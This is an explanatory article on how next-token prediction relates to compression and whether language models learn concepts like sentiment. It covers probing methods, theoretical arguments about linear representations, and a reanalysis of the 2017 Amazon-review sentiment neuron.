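# Compression and learned concepts in language models: sentiment and the evidence from probing

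## The claim that compressing text produces concepts, and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, word fragment or character, depending on the model. During training, a program runs the network over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to raise the probability of what actually came next. The text has no labels for topic, grammar or opinion.

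Some internal numbers in networks trained only to predict text come to track things like opinion. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). They found that one of the 4,096 numbers in its internal state tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. In OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers wrote that they were "very surprised" by the result and believed it to be a general property of certain large networks that learn by predicting what comes next.

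Sentiment, meaning whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude, is a latent variable. Reviewers don't record it directly, but it affects which words they choose. A common explanation of why a network should learn sentiment relies on data compression. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and a compressor can shrink text a lot only if it exploits whatever shaped the text, including the writer's opinion. The step from prediction to compression is a theorem, but whether compression produces concepts is mostly an empirical question, and discussions of it often conflate several claims.

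### Why predicting text is compressing it

Lossless compression means encoding a text in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore it exactly. Suppose a text uses only three symbols, A, B and C, and a model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every step. An encoder can write A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. None of these codes is the start of another, so a decoder can split a run of bits in only one way. AABC becomes 001011, which takes six bits instead of the eight needed with two bits per symbol.

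A symbol with probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode, so A takes 1 bit and B and C take 2 bits each. If the symbols occur independently with those probabilities, the average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits per symbol, and by Shannon's source coding theorem no lossless code has a lower average. A worse model needs more bits. For example, a model that swapped the probabilities of A and C would use 2 bits for each A and 1 bit for each C, averaging 1.75 bits per symbol on the same text.

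Real models produce probabilities like 0.37, which calls for a code 1.43 bits long, but the code for a single symbol must be a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the text as a whole. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices as wide as the model's probabilities: A gets 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, and C gets the rest. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, then divides that slice using the model's probabilities for the next symbol, and so on. If the probabilities stay the same, the slice after AB runs from 1/4 to 3/8. Its width, 1/8, is the product of the two symbols' probabilities, and three bits are enough to identify it. The decoder runs the same model, cuts the same slices and reads off the symbols. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) put the overhead of this method at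 no more than 2 bits for a complete text of any length.

The sum of those −log2 p costs is also what training minimizes. The standard loss, cross-entropy, averages them over the symbols that really occurred, which is why Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe current training as using a "maximum-compression objective". (Software often takes the natural logarithm instead; dividing by 0.693 turns the result into bits.)

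Turning a compressor back into a predictor works less well. Delétang and colleagues tried it with gzip, a common file compressor. They appended each candidate symbol to the text, compressed the result, and treated the symbols that lengthened the file least as the most likely. When they used this method to fill in the missing halves of images, the results were much noisier than a language model's. Mazor and colleagues have since proved that a next-symbol predictor and a compressor are interchangeable to within 2 bits if the compressor is monotone, meaning that its codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts. Without that property, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, there are sources of text that one efficient program compresses to the theoretical minimum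 but no efficient program predicts well. The slogan that compression is prediction is therefore too strong, but the argument about concepts starts from a predictor, and turning a predictor into a compressor does work.

### From a Wikipedia prize to language models

Compression was proposed as a test of machine intelligence well before OpenAI's 2017 experiment. In 1999 Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as filling in the blank in "Roses are ___". In 2006 Marcus Hutter began paying for smaller encodings of a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, and in 2020 he enlarged the contest to one gigabyte and €500,000. The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, explains that intelligence is hard to define, while file sizes are exact numbers. The prize scores only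 size, but the OpenAI experiment turned attention to what a predictor represents internally. In a March 2023 interview, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever argued more generally that a network that compresses text really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. Later that year Delétang and colleagues measured how well large language models compress.

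Compression is usually measured in bits per byte, which is the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes. A byte is eight bits and holds one character of plain English text, so uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Bits per token would be a poor unit because different models cut text into tokens of different lengths (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*). The Amazon review model reached 1.12 bits per byte on reviews. The table gives figures for enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia snapshot. The fx2-cmix figure comes from the prize page and the rest from Delétang and colleagues.

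| Compressor | Bits per byte | Includes the size of the program or model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 2.58 | yes |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 1.84 | yes |
| fx2-cmix (prize record, September 2024) | 0.89 | yes |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 0.66 | no |
| Chinchilla 70B | about 1,121 | yes |

The last row includes Chinchilla's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, because a decoder needs them. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) explains that the prize counts the decompressor because an entrant could otherwise put a copy of the file inside it and compress the text to nothing. The same worry applies to concepts, since a network could lower its loss by storing passages instead of tracking what they are about. (Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so its 0.66 may partly reflect memorization.) Huang and colleagues reply that the size of the weights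 becomes negligible once a model compresses enough text. Delétang and colleagues mention another way of counting, in which the receiver gets the training script instead of the weights and trains its own copy of the network as the text arrives. Counted this way, even a large network can be a compact description of its training text.

### Compression inside the network

Researchers also use "compression" for a process in which the network's internal state may lose details of the input that don't help predict the output. This is lossy compression, as in MP3 files, which drop sound that people can't hear. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) treat training itself as lossy compression and explicitly distinguish it from the lossless compression that Delétang and colleagues studied.

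Conklin and colleagues estimate how much information a language model's internal state carries about the input and about the text to come. An ideally compressed state keeps only the information about the input that is relevant to the text to come. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the state's information about the text to come rose first. Its information about the input then fell as the loss levelled off. Smaller models compressed little late in training. The main estimates describe the input by single tokens or runs of up to four, so they measure information about local wording and can't by themselves show whether the state retains something as broad as a reviewer's opinion.

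A calculation by Mahoney shows the difference between lossless and lossy compression. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence expressing the same idea, a lossless code needs log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, to record which one the writer chose. A network's internal state could drop that choice and keep the idea, but lossless coding doesn't require it to. A network could in principle reach a low loss while keeping plenty of useless detail, so a good score in bits per byte is not evidence that the network has discarded anything.

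### Activations, directions and probes

When a network processes a text, every intermediate result is a number. A unit (or neuron) is a place in the network where one of these numbers appears, and the number it holds for a given text is its activation. The Amazon review model has 4,096 units, so its state after processing a review is a list of 4,096 numbers. A large modern model produces such a list at every layer for every position in the text.

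A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each of those activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number, the readout. For example, if a network's three units have activations of 0.5, −1 and 2 on some review, and the weights are 1, 0 and 0.5, the readout is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. If the readout is high on favorable reviews and low on unfavorable ones, the network represents sentiment linearly. The word "direction" comes from picturing the activations as a point in space and the weights as an arrow; the readout measures how far the point lies along the arrow. Reading a single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

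Single units are often a bad place to look for a concept because many respond strongly to several unrelated things, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Directions work better, but they don't capture everything. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

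To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe. They freeze the network, run labeled reviews through it, record the activations and fit weights that predict the labels. Then they test those weights on reviews not used in the fitting. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network at some point without affecting it.

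Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from labels, so a good score may reflect what the probe learned and not what the network holds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes one check, which is to give the probe random labels that it can only memorize and see how much worse it does. Another is to probe an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's test on images of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

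### Five claims about one network

"The network learned the concept of sentiment" can mean any of the following.

1. The information is present in the activations. Any readout, however complicated, bears on this if it beats chance on new text.
2. A simple readout can recover it. The evidence here comes from linear probes, set against untrained networks and random labels.
3. The model uses it. Only interventions test this directly: remove or change the direction while the model runs, and measure what happens to its predictions.
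4. It behaves like the human concept on new material. Tests on unfamiliar kinds of text bear on this, as do comparisons with people's judgments.
5. Compression produced it, and not the architecture, the optimizer or the choice of data. This calls for comparisons between networks that differ in how well they compress and in as little else as possible, or for artificial data whose hidden structure the experimenter knows.

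The claims about presence, readability and use have close parallels outside AI. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. It distinguishes carrying information from carrying it in a usable format, and both from actually using it. In its example of an unusable format, signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could find it.

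The presence of information in a layer's activations shows little by itself. Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network computes its activations from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but never add any, as Alain and Bengio point out. Later layers can, however, make the information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw computer code of the image file. The code contains more information than the picture, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

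A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy on models whose training examples all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not have helped with the task, yet probes learned to predict it from the activations. If an intervention removes a direction and nothing changes, the model may hold a redundant copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. A clear effect is therefore stronger evidence than no effect.

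Researchers define "feature" differently, which makes these claims easier to confuse. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, so calling something a feature in their sense implies that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues apply the term to any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate.

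Whether the network appears to have learned the human concept depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an early set of word representations, scored 75% on one test of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and below 30% on a larger one. A direction that separates favorable from unfavorable product reviews could likewise depend on a few telltale words. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises the same issue for compressors in general. A zip program shrinks a file by exploiting repeated strings and frequent symbols, without understanding the subject, so a test needs to establish whether a given compressor exploits structure in the subject matter or only in the wording.

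The claim about cause is the hardest to establish, and Radford and colleagues did not claim to have established it. They called it an open question why their model recovered sentiment so cleanly. They suggested that sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting reviews, which fits the compression argument. But they had chosen reviews to get a good representation of sentiment. They also thought the architecture might have helped align the concept with a single unit, because its gates act on each unit separately. We can't tell these explanations apart by studying only one network.

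## What good prediction requires a network to keep track of

For a made-up language with two words, we can calculate exactly how much knowing the sentiment of a review helps predict its words, and what a predictor has to compute to use it. Nobody can do the same calculation for real reviews, so for those we have to rely on more general arguments, only some of which have been proved.

### Reviews made of two words

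Suppose every review is a string of the words "good" and "bad". Half of the writers are pleased and half are displeased, and each word is "good" with probability 0.8 if the writer is pleased and 0.2 if the writer is displeased. The two words are equally common across all reviews, so a predictor that ignores sentiment gives each a probability of 1/2 and needs 1 bit to encode each word, however long the review is.

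A predictor given the writer's sentiment from the start would need fewer bits. For a pleased writer, it would use −log2 0.8 = 0.32 bits for each "good" and −log2 0.2 = 2.32 bits for each "bad", an average of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.722 bits per word. For a displeased writer, the two words' probabilities are reversed and the average is the same.

The predictor doesn't have the sentiment, but inferring it costs very little. The ideal predictor gives a whole review the average of two probabilities: the one it would have if the writer were pleased and the one it would have if the writer were displeased. That average is at least half of the probability under the writer's true sentiment, and halving a probability adds exactly 1 bit. So the ideal predictor pays 0.722 bits per word plus at most 1 bit for the entire review. Over 10 words that is at most 8.2 bits instead of 10, a saving of at least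 1.8 bits. Over 100 words the saving is at least 26.8 bits. (These are averages over many reviews. On a review with equal numbers of both words, ignoring sentiment would have been cheaper.)

To get this saving, the predictor needs to track only one number, the log-odds that the writer is pleased, which is log2(P(pleased)/P(displeased)). It starts at 0. A pleased writer is four times as likely as a displeased one to write "good", so by Bayes' rule each "good" multiplies the odds by 4, which adds log2 4 = 2 bits to the log-odds, and each "bad" subtracts 2 bits.

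| Words so far | Log-odds (bits) | Probability that the writer is pleased | Probability that the next word is "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| good | 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| good good | 4 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| good good bad | 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| good good bad bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| good good bad bad bad | −2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Nothing else about the review helps predict what comes next. A review with 51 "good"s and 50 "bad"s, in any order, leads to the same prediction as a review with just one "good".

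The log-odds is also twice the number of "good"s minus twice the number of "bad"s. In this language, estimating the writer's opinion and counting words are the same computation, so either description would fit a network that reached the ideal loss. Telling them apart would require a different kind of text, with phrases like "not good".

Suppose that one such word occurs in every 100 bytes of a review, and that nothing else in the text depends on sentiment. Tracking sentiment then saves at most 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per 100 bytes, or about 0.003 bits per byte. The Amazon review model reached 1.12 bits per byte, so this would be about 0.25% of its loss. A megabyte of reviews would shrink by about 350 bytes. A weak compressor can save far more by modeling spelling, common words and grammar, which suggests why it might miss sentiment altogether. These figures are only illustrative, because in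 real reviews many words carry some evidence of opinion and they don't occur independently of one another. The true saving could be quite different.

### What an ideal predictor has to distinguish

The log-odds in this example is a simple case of a belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the possible hidden states of whatever produced the text, given what it has read. The hidden state in the example was a writer's fixed opinion, but a hidden state can also change as the text goes on. Suppose the writer's mood flips with probability 0.1 after each word. If the first word is "good", the writer was pleased with probability 0.8 when writing it. The next word depends on the mood after the possible flip, which is pleased with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Because the mood can change, recent words count for more than old ones. The probability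 that the writer is pleased when writing the next word is 0.43 after "good bad" and 0.57 after "bad good", whereas with a fixed opinion both would be 0.5.

A belief state can contain more information than prediction needs. If some displeased writers disliked the product and others disliked the delivery, but both groups chose their words in exactly the same way, a belief state would still include a probability for each group. No text could change the ratio of those probabilities, and no prediction would depend on it. Good prediction only requires a network to distinguish between hidden states when the difference affects the words, and these may not be the distinctions that people draw.

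Two beginnings of a text are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after either of them. A predictor can treat equivalent beginnings alike without losing accuracy. If it treats two inequivalent beginnings alike, it must get the probability of some continuation wrong, and encoding the text then takes more bits on average. A summary of the text so far is a sufficient statistic if predictions from it are as good as predictions from the full text. It is a minimal sufficient statistic if it also merges all equivalent beginnings. In the two-word language with fixed opinions, the log-odds is a minimal sufficient statistic.

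A predictor must make these distinctions, but a network could store them in many ways. It could hold the log-odds, the probability that the writer is pleased, or separate counts of "good" and "bad". It could also spread the number over thousands of units so that no weighted sum recovers it. Any encoding that distinguishes the same beginnings allows the same predictions and therefore the same compressed length.

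A network may not need to hold the summary at every moment. Suppose a full stop follows each word of our reviews. After "good", the next symbol is certain whatever the writer thinks. The Amazon review model is a recurrent network, which carries only its internal state from one byte to the next, so it would have to carry the log-odds past the full stop to use them later. Most current language models are transformers, which can use activations from all earlier positions at each new one. A transformer could leave the words uncounted when predicting the full stop and count them at the next position. The experiments on artificial data matter because researchers can't work out from theory alone where in a transformer to look for a belief state, or whether they will find one in readable form.

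### Sutskever's argument from joint compression

The best-known general argument that compression yields useful structure comes from *An observation on Generalization*, a talk Ilya Sutskever gave in August 2023 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he chose these ideas, which date from 2016, because he couldn't discuss OpenAI's current technical work.

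He started from a gap in learning theory. Supervised learning, which trains on labeled examples, guarantees that a model will do well on new examples from the same source if it does well on its training examples and has few enough degrees of freedom for their number. Learning without labels seemed to have no comparable guarantee. Researchers train a model to do one thing, such as predict text, but care about another, such as classifying reviews, and it isn't obvious why getting better at the first should help with the second.

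Sutskever asked his audience to imagine two files, X and Y. X might be a mass of unlabeled text and Y the data for a task. A very good compressor given both files will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint result should be no longer than the two separate results combined. The difference in length measures the structure the files share. In the two-word language, suppose X contains 1,000 reviews of 100 words each and Y lists the sentiments of their writers. On its own, Y takes 1,000 bits. But the reviews in X fall into two clearly separate groups, one mostly "good" and one mostly "bad". A compressor that has found the groups needs only about 1 more bit for all of Y, to record which group's writers were pleased.

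Sutskever then defined what it means to use unlabeled data well. Suppose an algorithm compresses Y with access to X. Its regret is how much further a better algorithm could have compressed Y with the same access. If the regret is low, no other algorithm could have gotten much more help from X.

In theory, a compressor with almost no regret exists. It replaces a file with the shortest program that outputs it, and the length of that program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. Any other compressor's decoder, combined with its compressed version of the file, is also a program that outputs the file, so the shortest program can't be longer than the two together. No other compressor can therefore beat the Kolmogorov complexity by more than the length of its decoder, which is the same for every file. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(Y|X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y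 when it can read X. By the same reasoning, no method of using X can beat K(Y|X) by more than the length of its own software.

Sutskever then connected this ideal to neural networks. Researchers have no good way to let a model consult an entire huge dataset, but he stated, without going through the proof, that compressing X and Y together works about as well as using K(Y|X). For a neural network, compressing them together amounts to ordinary training on both files, apart from the bits needed to describe the weights. A large network can simulate small programs, and Sutskever described gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights, as a search over programs. In his view, larger networks come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor and so have less regret.

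His evidence came from iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment with transformers that predicted the next pixel of an image. He used images because he granted that one can explain the behavior of GPT models without mentioning compression, by saying that they learn what text on the internet looks like. The iGPT models that predicted pixels more accurately also gave better results when researchers fitted a linear classifier to their activations.

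It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can find it for every file, and nobody has proved that gradient descent comes close to it. Sutskever said his account still involved a lot of hand-waving. Someone at the talk also pointed out that the order of the data affects what a neural network learns but doesn't matter for Kolmogorov complexity. The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* picks up this mismatch.

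Low regret also doesn't mean that the unlabeled data was useful. As Sutskever pointed out, if the unlabeled data X is random noise, even a perfect compressor gets no help from it. For reviews, the argument could show at most that a good enough compressor will use whatever information about sentiment the unlabeled text contains.

The most important gap for probing is that the argument is about the lengths of files and doesn't address activations. The compressor that saved 999 bits on the list of sentiments could have kept track of the two groups in any way. Near the end of the talk, Sutskever conceded that his theory doesn't explain why representations should be linearly separable, which is what makes a linear probe work. He thought there must be a deep reason and hoped someone would be able to state it.

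### Predictors with limited computation

The uncomputability problem has prompted theory about compressors with limited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed computing budget. For each program, they add its length in bits to the average number of bits it needs to encode the data, then pick the program with the smallest total. They call that program's length the data's epiplexity and treat it as the amount of structure that a predictor with this budget can extract. The bits that program needs to encode the data measure how much looks random to such a predictor.

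Under this definition, a concept has to earn its place. Suppose that the software for tracking sentiment in the diluted reviews took 10,000 bits to describe. At 0.00278 bits saved per byte, including it would pay off only for datasets larger than about 3.6 million bytes. (The 10,000 is invented, and ordinary training doesn't count program length explicitly.)

How well a program can predict a string depends heavily on its compute budget. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since the seed and the generator reproduce it. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can predict the string noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient predictors such a string has almost no epiplexity and looks almost entirely random. For these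 strings, how well Sutskever's ideal, the Kolmogorov compressor, performs doesn't indicate what a network can learn.

Predicting a text can also require a more complex process than producing it. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Sutskever's 2019 example of a murder mystery that reveals the culprit's name near the end. To predict the name, a reader has to solve the crime, but the author may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit. Similarly, the process that generates the two-word reviews picks a sentiment and then draws words. The predictor has to add up evidence, a step the generating process doesn't include.

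Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences built from eight symbols, in which each symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, gave the network some of them at the start, and withheld the rest. The network's final loss matched that of a predictor that used the given probabilities and estimated the missing ones from the sequence so far. In a harder test, they withheld part of the starting state of a scrambling process and had the network predict the result. The network could eventually learn to do this, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of withheld bits. So a latent variable can affect every prediction and still take too much computation to infer. Sentiment probably takes relatively little, since rough word counts already predict it fairly well.

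One of their results complicates the idea that better compression brings more concepts. They trained networks on a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that a simple rule updates again and again. Their rule produces "gliders", patterns that move along the row and collide. A network that must predict a much later row in a single pass can't apply the rule enough times, and Finzi and colleagues think it learns about gliders and collisions as a shortcut. They also trained networks that wrote out the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, these networks compressed the data better than the single-pass ones, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule itself. The best compressor then no longer needed the higher-level concept. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, where more computation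 should usually reveal more structure.

According to the same work, a model's final loss reflects what remains unpredictable, not how much structure the model had to learn to get there. In an experiment on chess games, some models were trained on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict and left the models with a higher loss, but their estimated epiplexity was also higher. They did as well as the other models on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. This result also bears on the question from Sutskever's audience about the order of the data. Liu and colleagues showed in experiments with artificial languages that models with equal losses can differ even when they are trained on the same data.

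Finzi and colleagues' main estimate of epiplexity is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level. By their estimates, English web text contains more structure than chess games or small images, and more than 99% of the information in the images is random detail. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so a high value for a collection of reviews wouldn't show that sentiment was part of that structure. Finzi and colleagues also warn that what a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

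### When low loss makes a linear classifier work

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) had already supplied part of what Sutskever's argument lacked. It proved that, under certain conditions, a low prediction loss guarantees that a linear classifier will do well.

Classification can be treated as sentence completion. To find out whether a movie review is favorable, one could compare the probabilities that ":)" and ":(" come next. This comparison is a linear classifier. It takes a weighted sum of the next-word probabilities, with a weight of 1 for ":)", −1 for ":(" and 0 for every other word. In practice, the next word is much more likely to be something like "The" than either emoticon. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review helps because it makes adjectives such as "good" or "boring" more likely to come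 next, and the classifier can give each adjective its own weight.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a linear classifier with moderate weights can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. Sentiment in the two-word language is a natural task. For a long review, the probability of "good" minus that of "bad" is nearly 0.6 if the writer is pleased and nearly −0.6 if the writer is displeased. Telling whether a review has an even number of words is not a natural task. The next-word probabilities determine the answer, because they reveal the number of "good"s minus the number of "bad"s, which is even exactly when the length is even. But the answer switches each time that difference goes up by one, so no single cutoff separates the two cases and a linear classifier can't solve the task.

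For natural tasks, the theorem puts a ceiling on the classifier's loss:

classification loss ≤ τ + B × √(2ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss that a linear classifier would have if it were given the true next-word probabilities, and B is the largest weight it may use. The model's excess loss, ε, is its prediction loss minus the lowest possible loss, measured with natural logarithms. γ is roughly the share of the training text that resembles the task's text. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones wherever its excess loss is small. A classifier that works with the true probabilities therefore works nearly as well with the model's.

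The ceiling is often too high to be useful. Take B = 1 and an excess loss of 0.01, about 0.014 bits per word. If all of the training text resembles the task, the second term is 0.14. If only a thousandth of it does, the term rises to 4.5, while a classifier that gives no answer at all has a loss of only 1 on a common measure, the hinge loss. The ceiling is this high because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on movie reviews. A model can be close to optimal overall and still miss sentiment, as in the diluted reviews above. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly, and they prove a tighter version that accounts for the actual pattern of errors.

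The theorem is also about a model's output probabilities, but a probe takes activations as input. Saunshi and colleagues show that the result extends to the final activations if the model's word vectors satisfy a further condition, which makes a certain summary of the output probabilities an exact linear function of those activations. The relation held only weakly in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, where the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the summary unexplained, depending on the dataset.

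Their experiments support the idea of sentence completion better than the last step of the theory. On sentences from movie reviews, a linear classifier that used GPT-2's final activations was right 87.5% of the time, and one that used only the predicted probabilities of at most 30 relevant words was right 82.6% of the time. So a good deal of the sentiment information that a probe can find is already in the model's next-word probabilities. But the activations did consistently better than the summary that the theory covers, and Saunshi and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't explain why.

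### Why concepts might lie along directions

Some linearity comes from the way a language model produces its output. In the last step, the model computes a score for each word in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activations by the matching entries of a vector stored for that word and adding the products. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "good" and "bad" is therefore the difference between their scores, which is a weighted sum of the final activations, with the "good" vector minus the "bad" vector as the weights. The same holds for any two words. In the two-word language, a model that predicted well would have to represent sentiment linearly in its final activations, since the ratio rises and falls with the log-odds.

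A concept usually involves many pairs of words, and the difference between the vectors in one pair need not be parallel to the difference in another. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" might be unrelated to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why such differences tend to be parallel. In its simplified model of language, every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A text determines some of the next word's concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but not the person's gender, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

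They describe two ways in which training can make the differences parallel. The simpler one applies when a concept is independent of all the others. In every text that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" are then the same as the odds of "man" against "woman". The log-odds for each pair are a weighted sum of the activations, with the pair's difference vector as the weights, so both vectors must give the same sum for each of those texts. The vectors must therefore be the same, except in parts of the space that the activations for those texts never reach.

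The second way comes from gradient descent and doesn't need independence. If a text settles that the next word is female, "king" should have probability zero. But e raised to any score is greater than zero, so training can keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely. Earlier research had shown that when gradient descent does this in a two-way classification problem, the weights settle toward the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Each pair of words that differ only in gender poses the same problem, so all of the difference vectors turn toward the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the difference vectors for each concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel).

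They also checked the theory on Meta's large language model LLaMA-2. The difference between the activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned more closely with the difference between French and Spanish words than with most unrelated concepts. The match was much looser than in the simulations. Real words don't correspond one-to-one to combinations of yes-or-no concepts, and the opinion in a long review isn't a property of the single next word, so the theory fits word pairs like "king" and "queen" better than sentiment.

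Even where a concept has a direction, prediction doesn't fully determine the geometry. If we double the first activation and halve the first entry of every word vector, all scores and predictions stay the same, but the angles between directions change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which any invertible linear change of coordinates in the activations, with a matching change in the word vectors, preserves the output probabilities. Park and colleagues proposed a way to choose the coordinates in 2024. Lee and colleagues explain in their survey that this choice connects three notions of linearity: word pairs for a concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The choice should also make the directions for concepts that can vary separately, such as gender and language,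 perpendicular to each other. Park and colleagues found that they were, but later work weakened this evidence by showing that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

How much the choice of coordinates matters depends on the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. If some weighted sum of the coordinates tracks sentiment, one will still do so after any invertible linear change of coordinates, but such a change can make a sentiment direction that was perpendicular to topic no longer perpendicular. A theorem described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points toward a tighter link between prediction and linearity. According to the survey, under some further conditions, certain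 linear properties hold either in all models with identical output probabilities or in none of them. Separately trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, though, so it is hard to say how far the theorem applies in practice.

The main problem for these theories is that the proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, just before the model scores the words. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. For sentiment, probing accuracy and the effect of steering both peak in the middle layers and decline toward the end of the network. Researchers found most of the known nonlinear representations in the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. One suggestion is that later layers can retrieve information more efficiently when it is stored linearly, but Lee and colleagues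 call that largely speculative.

Another possible factor is how often two things appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues, whose 2025 results Lee and colleagues summarize, tested whether a linear function could turn a model's activations for a subject, such as a country, into those for a related object, such as its capital. This worked for pairs that often appeared together in the training data, like countries and capitals, but failed for rarer ones, like companies and their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well. It is still unclear whether frequency causes this difference or is only correlated with it.

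## The 2017 sentiment neuron and its reanalysis

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit while looking for a better general-purpose representation of text. An earlier method, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on books to predict the sentences before and after a given one. Its representations did worse than ordinary supervised models at tasks like classifying product reviews. Radford and colleagues suspected that books differ too much from reviews and that the networks were too small to keep much detail. So they chose a very large body of text that resembled what they wanted to classify.

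The Amazon reviews date from May 1996 to July 2014 and total 38 billion bytes. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a kind of recurrent network in which each unit stores a number. When a byte arrives, the network uses multipliers called gates to set how much of each stored number to keep and how much of a new one to add. In the multiplicative version, the current byte also changes how the units affect one another. This version learned faster than a standard LSTM of the same size.

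A single pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors (GPUs). The network has about as many weights as there are reviews, or roughly one weight for every 460 bytes of text, so it can't have memorized much of that text.

### How a penalty on weights exposed the unit

To classify reviews, Radford and colleagues took the network's activations after the last byte of each review, squashed them to between −1 and 1, and trained a linear probe on them.

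They fitted this classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the quantity that training minimizes. A weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 (times a constant), and the penalty grows in proportion to the weight. A unit gets a nonzero weight only if using it reduces the classifier's error by more than the penalty it adds, so most weights stay at exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty squares the weights, so a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 (times a constant), and almost any unit that helps a little gets some weight.

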